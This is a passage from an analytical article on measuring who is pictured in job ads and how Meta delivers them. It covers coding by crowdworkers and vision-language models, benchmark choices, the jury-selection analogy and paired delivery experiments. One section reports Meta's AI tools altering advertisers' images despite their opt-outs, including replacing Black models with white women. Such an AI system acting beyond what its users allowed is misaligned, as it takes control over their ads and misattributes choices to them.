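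How long an ad runs distorts a count of men and women only if it is related to who is pictured. For example, a large haulier that recruits all year could leave the same stock photograph of a man in place for months, while a small firm fills its one vacancy in a week. The distortion also depends on the question. A snapshot is the right sample for describing which ads were available to job seekers that day, but a poor one for describing what employers tend to choose.

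The standard correction weights each ad by one divided by the number of days it ran. Without end dates for US job ads, a researcher would have to check every day and record when each one disappeared. An easier method is to keep only ads that started recently. In the example, keeping those that started in the last three days leaves three of each kind, because neither kind has had time to expire. But this reduces the sample from 33 ads to 6, and ads that run for less than three days would still be underrepresented.

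Snapshots also distort counts of employers. A firm that advertises for one week a year has about a 2% chance of appearing on a given day, while a firm that always advertises will always appear. A firm that pictures a man in January and a woman in February appears in a January snapshot to show only men, so a longer collection period would probably have lowered the 57% figure.

Advertisers' habits can also change quickly. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova collected ads from the job site Monster in autumn 2021 and again in October 2022. Women's share of the people in its ads for technicians rose from 28% to 67%, because by 2022 most of its ads used the same picture of a mixed group. They could make this comparison only because they had saved the older ads.

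### Coding people by eye

Even when coders agree on what they see, their instructions affect the result. In a separate exercise, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova had crowdworkers code the ads of 18 selected advertisers, including Uber, the New York police and three job aggregators. The workers counted everyone in the picture, not just the people doing the job, as in the truck and nurse study. A photograph of a female nurse with a male patient would be coded as 50% female in this exercise, but 100% female in the truck and nurse study.

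The way unclear cases are counted also affects the results. About 9% of the annotations in this exercise were "other", meaning the workers could not determine the person's gender or race. The researchers kept these people in the total when calculating women's share. If an advertiser's pictures contain 45 women, 45 men and 10 people of unclear gender, women's share is 45% under this rule and 50% if the unclear cases are left out. Workforce statistics have no unclear category, so comparing them with the 45% would show a shortage of women created by the counting rule.

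Coders judge how people look, which may differ from how those people identify. This matters less when studying an ad's message, because job seekers also judge only from the picture. But crowdworkers may interpret the picture differently from the job seekers the ad reached. The two researchers caution that their criteria for selecting workers may have skewed the group, and that crowdworkers who know one another can spread mistakes.

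### Coding people by machine

Software can now code the people in job ads at little cost. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025), for example, used the program DeepFace to infer the gender and race of people in a collection of ads. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can make the same inferences without special training.

Multimodal language models are usually accurate about gender when the person is clearly visible. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models on images from two collections of videos of volunteers. Seven of the eight accuracy scores were between 94% and 99%. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 95% on one collection but 49% on the other, about the same as guessing. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model validated on one set of pictures will work on another.

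A model that classifies individual pictures accurately can still misclassify many employers. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent. For a company with 15 pictures, all of men, the chance of at least one mistake is 37%, and a single mistake moves the company from "only men" to "both sexes". Using the share of a company's pictures that show men, instead of an all-or-nothing label, avoids most of this problem.

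Errors that favor one sex are harder to deal with. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that on tightly cropped faces, one model correctly classified 92% of men but only 69% of women, while two others were more accurate for women by 10 and 13 percentage points. If a set of ads pictured equal numbers of men and women, the first model would code only 38% of the people as women. Someone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

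true share of women = (coded share − rate at which men are coded as women) ÷ (rate at which women are coded correctly − rate at which men are coded as women)

With the model's unrounded rates, this is (0.383 − 0.082) ÷ (0.685 − 0.082), or 50%. The rates have to be measured on the job ads, because drivers in cabs are harder to classify than cropped faces. People therefore still need to code a random sample of the ads. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) describes more general methods that also use human-coded samples, and warns that even accurate machine labels can bias later statistical analysis.

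The largest risk in coding job ads comes from workers whose gender is not visible, such as a driver behind a reflective windshield. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small open models on generated images of faceless or obscured figures. There were 60 images for each of 15 occupations, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four answered "male" for every delivery driver and for 33% to 58% of nurses, depending on the model.

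Forcing the model to choose a gender would therefore exaggerate male dominance in truck ads. Suppose 100 pictures show 60 men, 15 women and 25 drivers of unclear gender. Excluding the unclear cases, 80% of the drivers are men. If the model labels all 25 as men, the figure becomes 85%, and the extra five points come from its tendency to label drivers as men. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026. The newer models may guess differently, but they also can't use a driver's face as evidence when the picture doesn't show it.

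Allowing the answer "unclear" reduces the problem. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier with that option and an option for mixed-gender groups, and applied it to almost 200 million figures in web images. In the 648 images that two people checked, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the human coders had chosen "unclear". The researchers also discarded figures less than 30 pixels wide or high, because machine and human labels did not match reliably below that size. A study of job ads could use the same rule for small figures in group photographs.

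Coding race is less reliable, whether people or machines do it. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.654 between the two human coders and averaged 0.638 between each of them and the classifier. The classifier agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is high. Disagreements often involved people who could be seen as White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

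*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found a similar problem in another classifier, which was accurate for Asian, Black and White faces but labeled Latino faces as Latino and Middle Eastern almost equally often. On this evidence, a count of Latino workers in US job ads would be unreliable. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova limited their analysis of race to Black and White people, the two largest groups in their data.

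Of the three traits, age is the one software identifies least accurately. In Elobaid's tests, the models came within five years of the person's age in 33% to 63% of cases. For people over 70 in one collection, the figure ranged from 8% to 40%. *VLAgeBench* (2026) reports better results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came within five years for 66% of faces in one dataset and 75% in another. The direction of the errors also matters, because US law against age discrimination protects workers from the age of 40. Phi-4's most common guess for people in their forties was 30, so a researcher who relied on it could conclude that an employer's ads showed no protected workers when they showed many.

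### Coding the words

Coders can use the text of ads that image coding has to ignore, including those from the 240 truck advertisers who pictured nobody. Text can also state an exclusion explicitly, so coders don't have to interpret a face. *ArabJobs* (El-Haj, 2025) compiles 8,546 job ads from recruitment sites in Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The sites labeled 56% of the ads as seeking men, 16% as seeking women and 28% as neutral. Some ads stated the requirement outright, in phrases such as "female employee required", and others described the wanted candidate as "beautiful".

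Arabic nouns have masculine and feminine forms, and writers often use the masculine for people in general, so some of the ads labeled male may have been open to women. English job titles such as "driver" and "nurse" have no grammatical gender, and a US employer who wants only men has good legal reasons not to say so. Researchers who work with English ads therefore look for subtler differences in wording.

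One method is to count words from a prepared dictionary. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used software called LIWC to calculate the proportion of words in job postings that fell into each of the software's categories. Research by Gaucher and colleagues (2011) associated women with "communal" language about relationships, and men with "agentic" language about power and achievement. Anyone can check such a count, but it ignores context, so a crude dictionary could treat "power tools" in a mechanic's ad as language about power.

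Another method is to have people code sentences and then train software on their codes. *Bias in Candidate Sourcing Communication* (Noon, Kroon and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 16,135 English-language job ads from the Dutch sites of LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor. Coders marked 5,947 sentences for warmth (an emphasis on people and teamwork) and competence (an emphasis on tasks, results and technical skill). The researchers trained 16 classifiers, chose the best for each trait and used them to score all 308,583 sentences in the collection.

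Ads from sectors with mostly male workers contained more competence wording and less warmth wording than ads from sectors with mostly female workers. But ads from mixed sectors were warmer than either, so warmth didn't rise steadily with the share of women. The differences were also small, with the sex and age makeup of the sector explaining no more than about 4% of the variation in warmth and 3% in competence across whole ads. Researchers can use these results to show a tendency across thousands of ads, but not to tell whether a particular employer's ad was aimed at men.

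The measurements were imprecise. In a test on five ads, the coders' agreement was 0.65 for warmth and 0.75 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement. The software was trained on the coders' judgments, so it could reproduce their inconsistencies. Restricting the study to English probably overrepresented international employers in the Netherlands relative to local ones.

Noon and colleagues found warmer ads in sectors with younger workers, the reverse of what they expected from stereotypes that portray older people as warm and younger people as competent. Sectors with older workers may advertise more senior positions, which call for experience and skill, although the researchers think their broad sample makes this explanation less likely. Whatever the cause, an investigator who treated competence wording as a sign that an employer wanted young people would have flagged the wrong sectors.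 A phrase such as "recent graduates" is a clearer sign of age preference than an ad's general tone.

Wording can have consequences even if no applicant notices it. The doctoral thesis that includes this study, *Hiring in the Digital Society* (2026), reports that platforms deliver job ads along similar stereotypical lines. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that agentic wording disadvantaged women when language models judged how well a job suited a candidate. The effect came mainly from the job description rather than the title, and it almost disappeared when the prompt put the model in the job seeker's position. It therefore depends on how an employer or recruitment site uses the software.

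Text also provides facts that a photograph seldom can, such as the job title, hours, qualifications and pay. Researchers can use these to check whether ads aimed at women offer worse terms. In El-Haj's collection, average pay in ads seeking men was 14% higher than in ads seeking women in Egypt, but lower than in ads seeking women in the United Arab Emirates. But only 3,265 of the 8,546 ads stated a salary. GPT-4 estimated the rest from other details in the ads, so the gaps may partly reflect how the model estimated pay for such jobs.

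Asking a language model to guess an ad's intended audience carries the same risk. *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs* (2024) tested this on the text of climate campaign ads. When ads for older people didn't mention age, the models often assigned them to younger groups, with explanations based on stereotypes about who is interested in which topics. If a model labelled the haulage company's plain text about pay and hours "young men", the label would reflect the model's associations with trucking, whatever audience the company had selected.

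## Comparing the people in ads with a benchmark

A group's share of the people in job ads is high or low only relative to a benchmark, which is a population share that the researcher chooses. For the large advertisers that Nagaraj Rao and Korolova examined, 83% of truck images showed men and 71% of nurse images showed women. Both figures are well above half but below the workforce shares, which are 91.9% for men in trucking and 87.9% for women in nursing. The truck ads therefore show too few women compared with an even split, but more than one would expect from the workforce.

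### What each benchmark measures

Results for individual advertisers are also mixed. The occupation's majority sex appeared in more than half of the images with people for all 22 large truck advertisers and 17 of the 18 large nurse advertisers. Its share of those images exceeded its share of the workforce for only five of the truck advertisers and two of the nurse advertisers. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova call stereotypical images prevalent in this group partly because the majority sex's share of images was above 78% for 15 truck advertisers and 6 nurse advertisers. But a truck company whose images matched the workforce exactly would also be above 78%.

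An even split is a suitable benchmark for testing whether women and men who browse the ads are equally likely to see someone of their own gender. Women's share of the workforce is better for testing whether employers exaggerate an existing imbalance. But that imbalance may itself be a product of discrimination. If an industry has turned women away for decades, ads that reproduce the resulting imbalance will appear unbiased by this benchmark.

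The two answers can differ widely, as they do for Best Auto Service & Repair, another advertiser in the study. It used 100 distinct images with people, and 93 of them showed only men. Chance could not plausibly produce that from an even split. But women hold 4.2% of US jobs in installation, maintenance and repair, so the 7% of images that include women is slightly above their share of that workforce.

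Narrower benchmarks, such as the employer's own staff, drivers in the same region, or qualified people within commuting distance, can also reverse the conclusion. If women appear in 10% of the haulage company's pictures, that is more than their 8.1% share of truck drivers nationally, but less than their local share if they make up 15% of the region's licensed drivers. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova used national averages because earlier studies of images had done so and because regional figures were impractical for most of the jobs. They leave open whether the advertiser or the platform should set the standard.

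An employer might be unable to match a benchmark exactly, even if it wanted to. With 20 pictures of one person each, it can show 18 men (90%) or 19 (95%), but not 91.9%.

The comparison with the workforce is also rough because workforce statistics count people, while the 83% and 71% count pictures. If the haulage company had nine pictures of a man alone and one of a man with nine women, men would appear in 100% of its pictures but make up only 53% of the people in them. The gap between 83% and 91.9% is small enough for group photographs to matter, but the gap between 71% and 87.9% is harder to explain this way.

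### When every picture shows the same sex

An advertiser that never pictures a woman looks more suspicious than one that pictures a few. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova give two examples: HireMaster, which showed men in all seven of its images of truck drivers, and Total Nurses Network, which showed women in all ten of its images of nurses. Whether such a run is surprising depends on the benchmark and the number of pictures. If each picture shows one person drawn independently from a population, the chance that all of them show the majority sex is that sex's share multiplied by itself once for each picture:

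| Advertiser | People drawn from the workforce | People drawn from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| HireMaster, seven images of men | 0.919⁷ = 55% | 0.5⁷ = 0.8% |
| Total Nurses Network, ten images of women | 0.879¹⁰ = 28% | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1% |

A company that picked the seven drivers in its ads at random from the national workforce would have a 55% chance of picking only men. (Elsewhere the study lists eight such images for HireMaster, which lowers the chance to 51%.) Under the workforce benchmark, a truck advertiser would need at least 36 pictures, all of men, before the chance of that result fell below 5%. A nurse advertiser would need 24 pictures, all of women. Against an even split, five pictures of the same sex are enough.

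The same calculation can be applied to all the large advertisers. If the 22 truck advertisers had drawn the people in their ads from the workforce, about 5.7 would have shown only men, but only two did. If they had drawn from an even split of men and women, about 0.1 would have. Among the 18 nurse advertisers, about 1.8 would have shown only women if they had drawn from the workforce, but none did. The large advertisers were therefore less uniform than expected from the workforce, but far less balanced than expected from an even split.

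Advertisers with a single picture are at the other extreme. If the picture shows one person, it shows only one gender, whatever the employer intends. Among truck advertisers with a single picture, 76% showed only men. This is not strong evidence of exclusion, because a random draw of one driver from the workforce would produce a man 92% of the time. These advertisers still count toward the study's headline figure of 57%.

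All these calculations assume that each picture is an independent choice, which is doubtful. An employer may book one photographer for one afternoon, when the only driver on duty may be a man. HireMaster's seven pictures would then be a single draw, and even if half of all drivers were women, the chance of showing only men would be 50%, far above the 0.8% in the table. Dependence can also make a run of men less likely, since a designer who has already used six men may deliberately look for a woman. The figures are therefore best used to test whether a run of men is surprising, not to measure exactly how surprising it is.

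### Fifteen advertisers compared with their occupations

Crowdworkers had coded ads from 18 advertisers. For the 15 that were not job aggregators, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova compared the people in ads from autumn 2021 with the people working in a matching occupation, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data. They drew a conclusion only when the gap was larger than their calculated margin of error.

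| Group | Advertisers showing more than the workforce share | Advertisers showing less | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Black people | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| White people | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Most of these advertisers showed a higher share of women than their occupations employ. Women made up 48% of the people in the New York police's recruitment images but 17% of police officers. Similar businesses also differed from each other. Women were 75% of the people in Lyft's ads for drivers and 32% in Uber's, compared with 47% of gig workers. HopSkipDrive, which recruits drivers to take children to school, showed no Black people in 181 images, although 22% of school bus drivers are Black.

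Some results depended on which occupation the researchers matched to an advertiser. Women made up 91% of the people in Nurse Recruiter's ad images, plus or minus seven points. The researchers compared this with healthcare practitioners as a whole, of whom 74% are women, and concluded that the company over-represented women. If they had used the figure for nurses, 87.9%, as they did in the truck and nurse study, the result would have been inconclusive.

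More generally, the race comparison counts White people differently in the pictures and in the benchmark. The crowdworkers had to code each person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, so a Hispanic person in a picture did not count as White. In the BLS figures, Hispanic people can be of any race, and most are in the White total. The pictures would therefore seem to have too few White people even if they matched the workforce perfectly. This can't account for the largest gaps, such as DoorDash's 17% White against a benchmark of 79%, but it makes the count of 12 advertisers unreliable.

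The margins of error are also too narrow. The researchers calculated them from the number of annotations, and two workers annotated every copy of every image. Best Buy had 147 images but only three distinct ones, so the researchers got its margin of six points by counting repeated views of three pictures as hundreds of separate observations. A margin for how Best Buy chooses pictures should be based on its three choices, and the same formula would then give 56 points.

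Only 5 of the 14 firm conclusions about women remain if the margins of error are recalculated from the number of distinct images with people. Instacart, Lyft, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and UPS still show more women than the benchmark, and a recruiter for education jobs still shows fewer. The conclusion about the New York police, which had six images, would no longer hold, although the researchers name the force as one that may be trying to diversify. The formula is crude for such small numbers, and group pictures contain more information than it allows for.

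### From a pattern to a motive

The job site Monster had the most ads of any advertiser in this part of the study, so the researchers could compare its pictures for different jobs. They identified the job from the web address to which each ad led. These are the results for the three most common occupations in 2021 and 2022:

| Occupation | Women | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 45% → 66% | 48% → 42% | 28% → 44% |
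| Security officer | 49% → 66% | 50% → 42% | 33% → 45% |
| Technician | 28% → 67% | 21% → 43% | 64% → 44% |

In 2021 Monster showed different people in ads for different jobs, such as a Black man for a pipe fitter, a White man for an IT recruiter and a White woman for a lactation consultant. The 2022 figures hardly differ between occupations because Monster used the same group picture in most of its ads that year. A researcher who saw only the 2022 ads for technicians might conclude that Monster was trying to attract women to technical work, when it was using the same picture for security guards.

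Nagaraj Rao and Korolova ran the 2021 pictures through a reverse image search and found that they were generic and did not appear on the employers' own pages. They took this as a sign of a possible deliberate attempt to discriminate. The search results make it unlikely that Monster had copied photographs of the employers' staff. But they are equally consistent with another innocent explanation, that someone had attached one stock photograph to each job title. Any photograph of one person links the job to one race and one gender. The change in 2022 shows that Monster could have used a mixed picture earlier, but not why it hadn't.

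Stock photographs can produce a skew even when the employer makes no decision about gender. The researchers cite earlier studies that found gender and racial bias in Google's image search results for occupations. If most pictures that come up for "truck driver" show men, an employer who takes the first suitable one will usually advertise with a man. This would still affect the women who see the ad, even though the employer was careless and wasn't trying to keep them out.

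Photographs of actual staff lead to a similar result for a different reason. A haulage company whose 12 drivers are all men can't photograph a female driver without hiring a model. Its pictures are accurate, but women can infer from them that they would be the first female driver there. The researchers suggest that Best Auto's images reflect its existing workforce.

Other employers deliberately picture people who are under-represented in the workforce, in order to reach them. DHS Logistics Solution's ads for truck drivers had three images with people, all of women. Black Career Network exists to recruit Black professionals and might reasonably picture only Black people. A rule that treated picturing only one group as an attempt to exclude others would flag both. Nine advertisers in the truck and nurse study pictured only the sex that is in the minority in the occupation, but most of them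 had just one distinct image, which is too few to establish that the choice was deliberate.

Suppose one truck employer in ten wants only men and always pictures only men, while the other nine picture drivers chosen at random from the workforce. Seven pictures, all of men, would raise the probability that an employer wants only men from 10% to 17%. With 36 pictures, all of men, it would be 70%. Both figures fall if the other employers rely on stock photographs or a single photo shoot, because they will then show only men more often.

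The researchers treat a large number of distinct images as a sign that an advertiser has thought about its message. That is reasonable, but it doesn't reveal what the advertiser thought. Comparing one employer's ads for different jobs is more informative. If the haulage company pictures women in its ads for office staff but never in its ads for drivers, it evidently has pictures of women and is assigning them by job. A shortage of stock photographs of women would explain this only if it were confined to driving, and the company's website could show whether it employs any female drivers. Collecting ads repeatedly over several months would also help, because a single photo shoot becomes a less plausible explanation with each new set of pictures.

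The same two researchers were more cautious in an earlier poster, *An Audit of Images Used by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Rao and Korolova, 2022). They described a significant difference from the workforce only as a "deviation in representation" and took no position on which kinds of image were lawful or ethical. In their 2023 paper, they call discrimination through image selection "a prevalent practice". The earlier wording fits their counts better, because the counts don't establish advertisers' motives. An ad can still be discriminatory without a discriminatory motive, since US law also considers how readers would understand it.

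### The comparison with jury selection

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova consider judging an advertiser's intent with the test that US courts use to decide whether a jury came from a fair cross-section of the community. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duren v. Missouri* (1979). All 12 jurors at Duren's trial were men. Missouri excused any woman who asked not to serve, and in Jackson County it treated women who failed to appear as having asked. Women were 54% of the county's adults, 26.7% of those summoned and 14.5% of those who came to court as potential jurors.

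A defendant has to show that the underrepresented group is distinctive, that its share of the jury pool is not fair and reasonable in relation to its share of the community, and that systematic exclusion in the selection process caused the shortfall. The state must then justify the imbalance. Duren succeeded because he could show that women were underrepresented in every weekly pool for nearly a year, and at which stages they had dropped out.

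Parts of this reasoning apply well to job ads. The U.S. Supreme Court judged a pool of 5,119 people, and it has never required the 12 jurors in a trial to match the makeup of the community. Judging the larger group is a sensible way to handle small numbers, and an employer could likewise be judged on a long series of pictures instead of a handful. The court also refused to use voter registration lists as the benchmark, even though the county drew its jurors from them. By the same logic, an existing workforce that has lost many women to earlier barriers is a poor benchmark for fairness.

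A census shows how many of the people eligible for jury service are women, because nearly every adult is eligible. Jobs can have narrower requirements, such as the license a truck driver needs, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova point out that neither the qualified population nor the relevant community is easy to establish for most jobs. A jury pool also consists of people the selection process admitted, whereas the people pictured in an ad are usually not applicants. A woman's absence from the picture therefore does not mean that the employer has excluded a woman from the job.

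The test also has no threshold for how large a gap is too large. Justice Rehnquist warned in his dissent that the Court would be playing "a constitutional numbers game" if it later accepted a share of women above 15% but substantially below 50%. An employer deciding how many women to picture in its ads would also have no threshold to follow.

The analogy fails as a measure of intent for a more basic reason. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in a footnote that a defendant who relies on the fair cross-section rule does not have to prove a discriminatory purpose, because the systematic imbalance is itself the violation. In cases brought under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the imbalance is instead evidence of purpose, which the state can rebut. Those cases are the better model for inferring motive, because they would let an employer explain that it photographed its own staff.

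A persistent gap is often not enough to establish even the weaker finding of systematic exclusion. *An (Un)fair Cross Section* (2015) notes that courts applying the test often require defendants to show how the jury selection procedure causes the imbalance. Duren could show that women dropped out between the questionnaire, the summons and the courtroom. A researcher with a set of finished ads sees only one stage of the employer's process and has no record of the pictures the employer rejected.

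### Pictures that the platform makes or alters

The picture in an ad is evidence of an employer's motive only if the employer, or an agency working for it, chose the picture. That is less certain now that Meta offers tools that change ads automatically. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, updated in February 2026, lists features that crop or expand an image, add text or stickers to it, and display a user's comment below the ad. According to Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated in June 2026, AI can also write alternative versions of an ad's text and create new backgrounds for products. Meta then delivers the background that the audience is most likely to respond to.

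It is unclear how many of these tools employers can use. BusinessLIVE's *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ad tools* (2023) reported that Meta had also barred job advertisers from using them. The restriction was looser by September 2024, when Rocha (2024) wrote in *Implementing Generative AI API Features for Ads Creative* that job ads "may not have immediate access" to all of the features. As of May 2026, Meta's rules for job ads limit the audiences that employers can select and do not mention AI-generated images. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that employers are barred from all of the tools, although some may still be unavailable to them.

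Advertisers who use the AI features through Meta's API are supposed to create an ad in a paused state, preview it and then activate it, which would mean they had approved the published picture. Some advertisers report that this doesn't always happen. In *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026), Brie Read, who founded the British tights brand Snag, said that Meta's AI had altered some of the company's ads even though Snag had opted out of every AI feature. She said the AI made larger models thinner and replaced Black models with white women. Anyone who coded those ads by the models' race would have attributed Meta's changes to Snag.

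A Meta spokesperson told Marketing Brew that the company runs such tests with a small share of ad impressions and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings (*Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026). An agency quoted in the same article said that AI features it had disabled kept switching back on. In June 2026, the outdoor retailer REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in a tool that distorted a photograph of a bicycle (PPC Land, *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed*, 2026).

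Sometimes the tool only makes a suggestion. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* describes how Meta suggested adding men to an ad for a women's networking group in Montana. An advertiser who accepts such a suggestion has chosen the picture, though with less thought than if they had commissioned it. Meta says advertisers are responsible for reviewing the AI's output. None of these examples is a job ad, and most rely on the advertisers' own accounts. They show that the advertiser may not have chosen the person in a picture, but not how often this happens in recruitment.

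Generated variants also make the counting methods less reliable. If software produces 15 versions of one photograph of a male driver, each with a different crop or background, a program that removes duplicates may keep many of them. The haulage company would then appear to have chosen many images when it had chosen one, and the number of distinct images would no longer indicate effort. A researcher can reduce this problem by grouping pictures that evidently come from the same original and counting each group once.

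Employers can also generate images of people, and the software may introduce a stereotype. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite a 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues in which image generators portrayed care workers almost exclusively as women and chief executives exclusively as men. Newer generators may behave differently. But if an employer asks for "a truck driver" and accepts the first result, the person's gender may reflect the generator's default rather than the employer's choice, much as a stock photograph may not reflect a deliberate choice of gender.

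Automatic image selection creates a further difficulty that predates generative AI. An advertiser can supply several pictures and let Meta decide which one each person sees. The haulage company might upload five pictures of men and five of women, and Meta might show the pictures of men to nearly everyone. A balanced set of pictures in the library therefore does not guarantee that job seekers saw a balanced set. Rao and Korolova noted in 2022 that outsiders could not study this kind of personalization through the library.

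Meta's AI labels give only limited help in telling whether the people pictured in ads are real. Meta attaches an "AI info" label, usually in a menu on the ad, when its own or other companies' AI tools have created or significantly edited the image. But it warns that not all ads made with its tools carry the label yet, and minor changes such as resizing do not require one. According to the UK version of the page, which is more useful for counting people, the label appears at the top of the ad, beside the word "Sponsored", when an image contains a photorealistic human generated by Meta's tools. The UK page also states that Meta does not label ads made with other companies' tools. An unlabelled photograph may therefore still be AI-generated, and the label does not identify who decided what the person would look like.

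Advertisers can use Meta's API to retrieve the list of automatic features that were switched on for an ad. That list would help separate the employer's decisions from Meta's, but the library's entry for a US job ad does not include it.

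## What experiments show about the effect of an image on delivery

While an ad runs, Meta gives the advertiser data that the library withholds from everyone else, including how many people have seen the ad and their breakdown by age, gender and location. Researchers can therefore study delivery by buying ads, changing one feature at a time and comparing the audiences. The results show how Meta's system delivered the researchers' own ads. Using these results to interpret an employer's ad in the library requires assumptions about that ad, its audience and the year it ran.

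### Separating the platform's choices from everything else

Suppose the haulage company opened its ad to all adults and 80% of the viewers were men. Meta's predictions might have caused the imbalance, but more men might have been online that day, or other advertisers might have outbid the company for women. Researchers can separate these explanations by running paired ads with the same targeting, budget and timing, so that both compete for the same users against the same advertisers. If one audience is 80% men and the other 50%, and the gap is too large to be chance, a difference between the ads must have caused it.

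Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on ads for their 2019 study. They usually kept the budget at $20 a day because they had found that the budget alone could change the share of viewers who were men. In one experiment, they advertised a bodybuilding website and a cosmetics website to US adults, with no gender targeting. When the ads had only a link and a blank picture, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. Adding a headline and text changed little. With real pictures, over 75% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers were men and over 90% of the cosmetics ad's viewers were women.

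In another run, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. Viewers' reactions were therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, and the researchers suspected that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures themselves.

One experiment tested whether software's classification of an image affects who is shown an ad, using ten pictures made 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. Half the pictures had a stereotypical appeal to men and half to women. When the ads were open to all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible pictures meant to appeal to men and about 45% men for those meant to appeal to women, much like the visible versions. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures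 they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that software classified the images and used the result in delivery. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a pictured person's gender, because the pictures differed in subject matter.

### Ads for different jobs

Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each ad to real vacancies. They ran five versions of each ad for 24 hours, picturing a White man, a White woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody. Men made up over 90% of the audience for the lumber ads, while women made up as much as 85% of the audience for the supermarket ads and over 65% for the janitor ads. The targeting and bidding were the same throughout, so the differences came from the ads. But ads for different jobs differed in title, text, picture and link, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

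The campaign group Global Witness found similar differences outside the United States. In 2021 it advertised four kinds of job to adults in the United Kingdom without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots, while women made up 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse ad and 77% for the psychologist ad. The group later ran job ads in other countries, including France and the Netherlands, and its Dutch results contributed to the ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. These experiments show that ads for different jobs reach very different audiences in several countries, but they don't isolate the effect of the picture either.

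A platform could object that such differences reflect qualifications. If fewer women than men can operate logging equipment, showing them fewer ads for logging jobs might be defensible, and US law lets employers state a preference based on a genuine occupational requirement. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this objection by pairing employers that offer similar jobs but have different proportions of women on their staff:

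| Job | Employer or sector with fewer women | Employer or sector with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewelry stores |

Someone who can deliver pizza can usually deliver groceries. If Facebook shows the Domino's ad to more men than the Instacart ad, qualifications are therefore a poor explanation. The researchers ran each pair on three separate audiences, on both Facebook and LinkedIn, with a budget of $50 per ad. They judged each difference with a standard test for two proportions:

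Z = (women's share of audience 1 − women's share of audience 2) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p is women's share of the two audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. If the platform treated both ads alike, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. On Facebook, all nine runs passed this threshold when the researchers asked for "conversions", meaning actions such as submitting an application. The Instacart and Netflix ads' audiences had a higher share of women than those of the ads paired with them, matching the direction of the imbalance among staff.

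On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs passed the threshold, and only barely. In one of the other eight, women received 233 of the 474 impressions of the Domino's ad for which the researchers could infer gender (49%), and 232 of 426 for the Instacart ad (54%), which gives a Z of about −1.6. With samples of this size, the gap would have to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be significant, so the test could have missed a small skew on LinkedIn. The researchers also had to infer gender from the viewer's county, which LinkedIn hid for 31% to 44% of impressions.

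Comparing ads for two jobs that require the same skills rules out qualifications as the cause of a skew better than it rules out interest. Women might prefer working for Instacart, perhaps because of its hours, and click on its ads more often. A system that predicts clicks could then show that ad to more women. Imana and colleagues argue that a platform cannot justify a skew by saying that it improves engagement, but their figures alone do not settle that legal argument.

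The job ads in this experiment showed only company logos or offices, with no people, and their audiences still differed by gender. A researcher using an ad library therefore cannot assume that the 240 truck advertisers who showed no people reached men and women evenly.

### Inferring the race of an audience

Meta does not report viewers' race to advertisers, so researchers infer it from location, using voter records from states where voters give their race when they register. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) uploaded a list of White voters in Florida and an equal number of Black voters in North Carolina, and Facebook matched the names and addresses to accounts. The researchers counted anyone who saw the ad in Florida as White, because they had targeted only White voters there.

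With a single list of White Floridians and Black North Carolinians, the researchers could mistake a difference between states for a difference between races. Suppose an ad has no racial skew, but Floridians use Facebook more and receive 300 of every 500 impressions. The researchers would calculate a 60% White audience. They therefore ran a second copy of the ad with the races reversed, so that the Floridians were Black and the North Carolinians White. Floridians again receive 300 impressions, so this copy appears to have a 40% White audience. Together, the copies have 500 White and 500 Black impressions, which correctly shows no racial skew.

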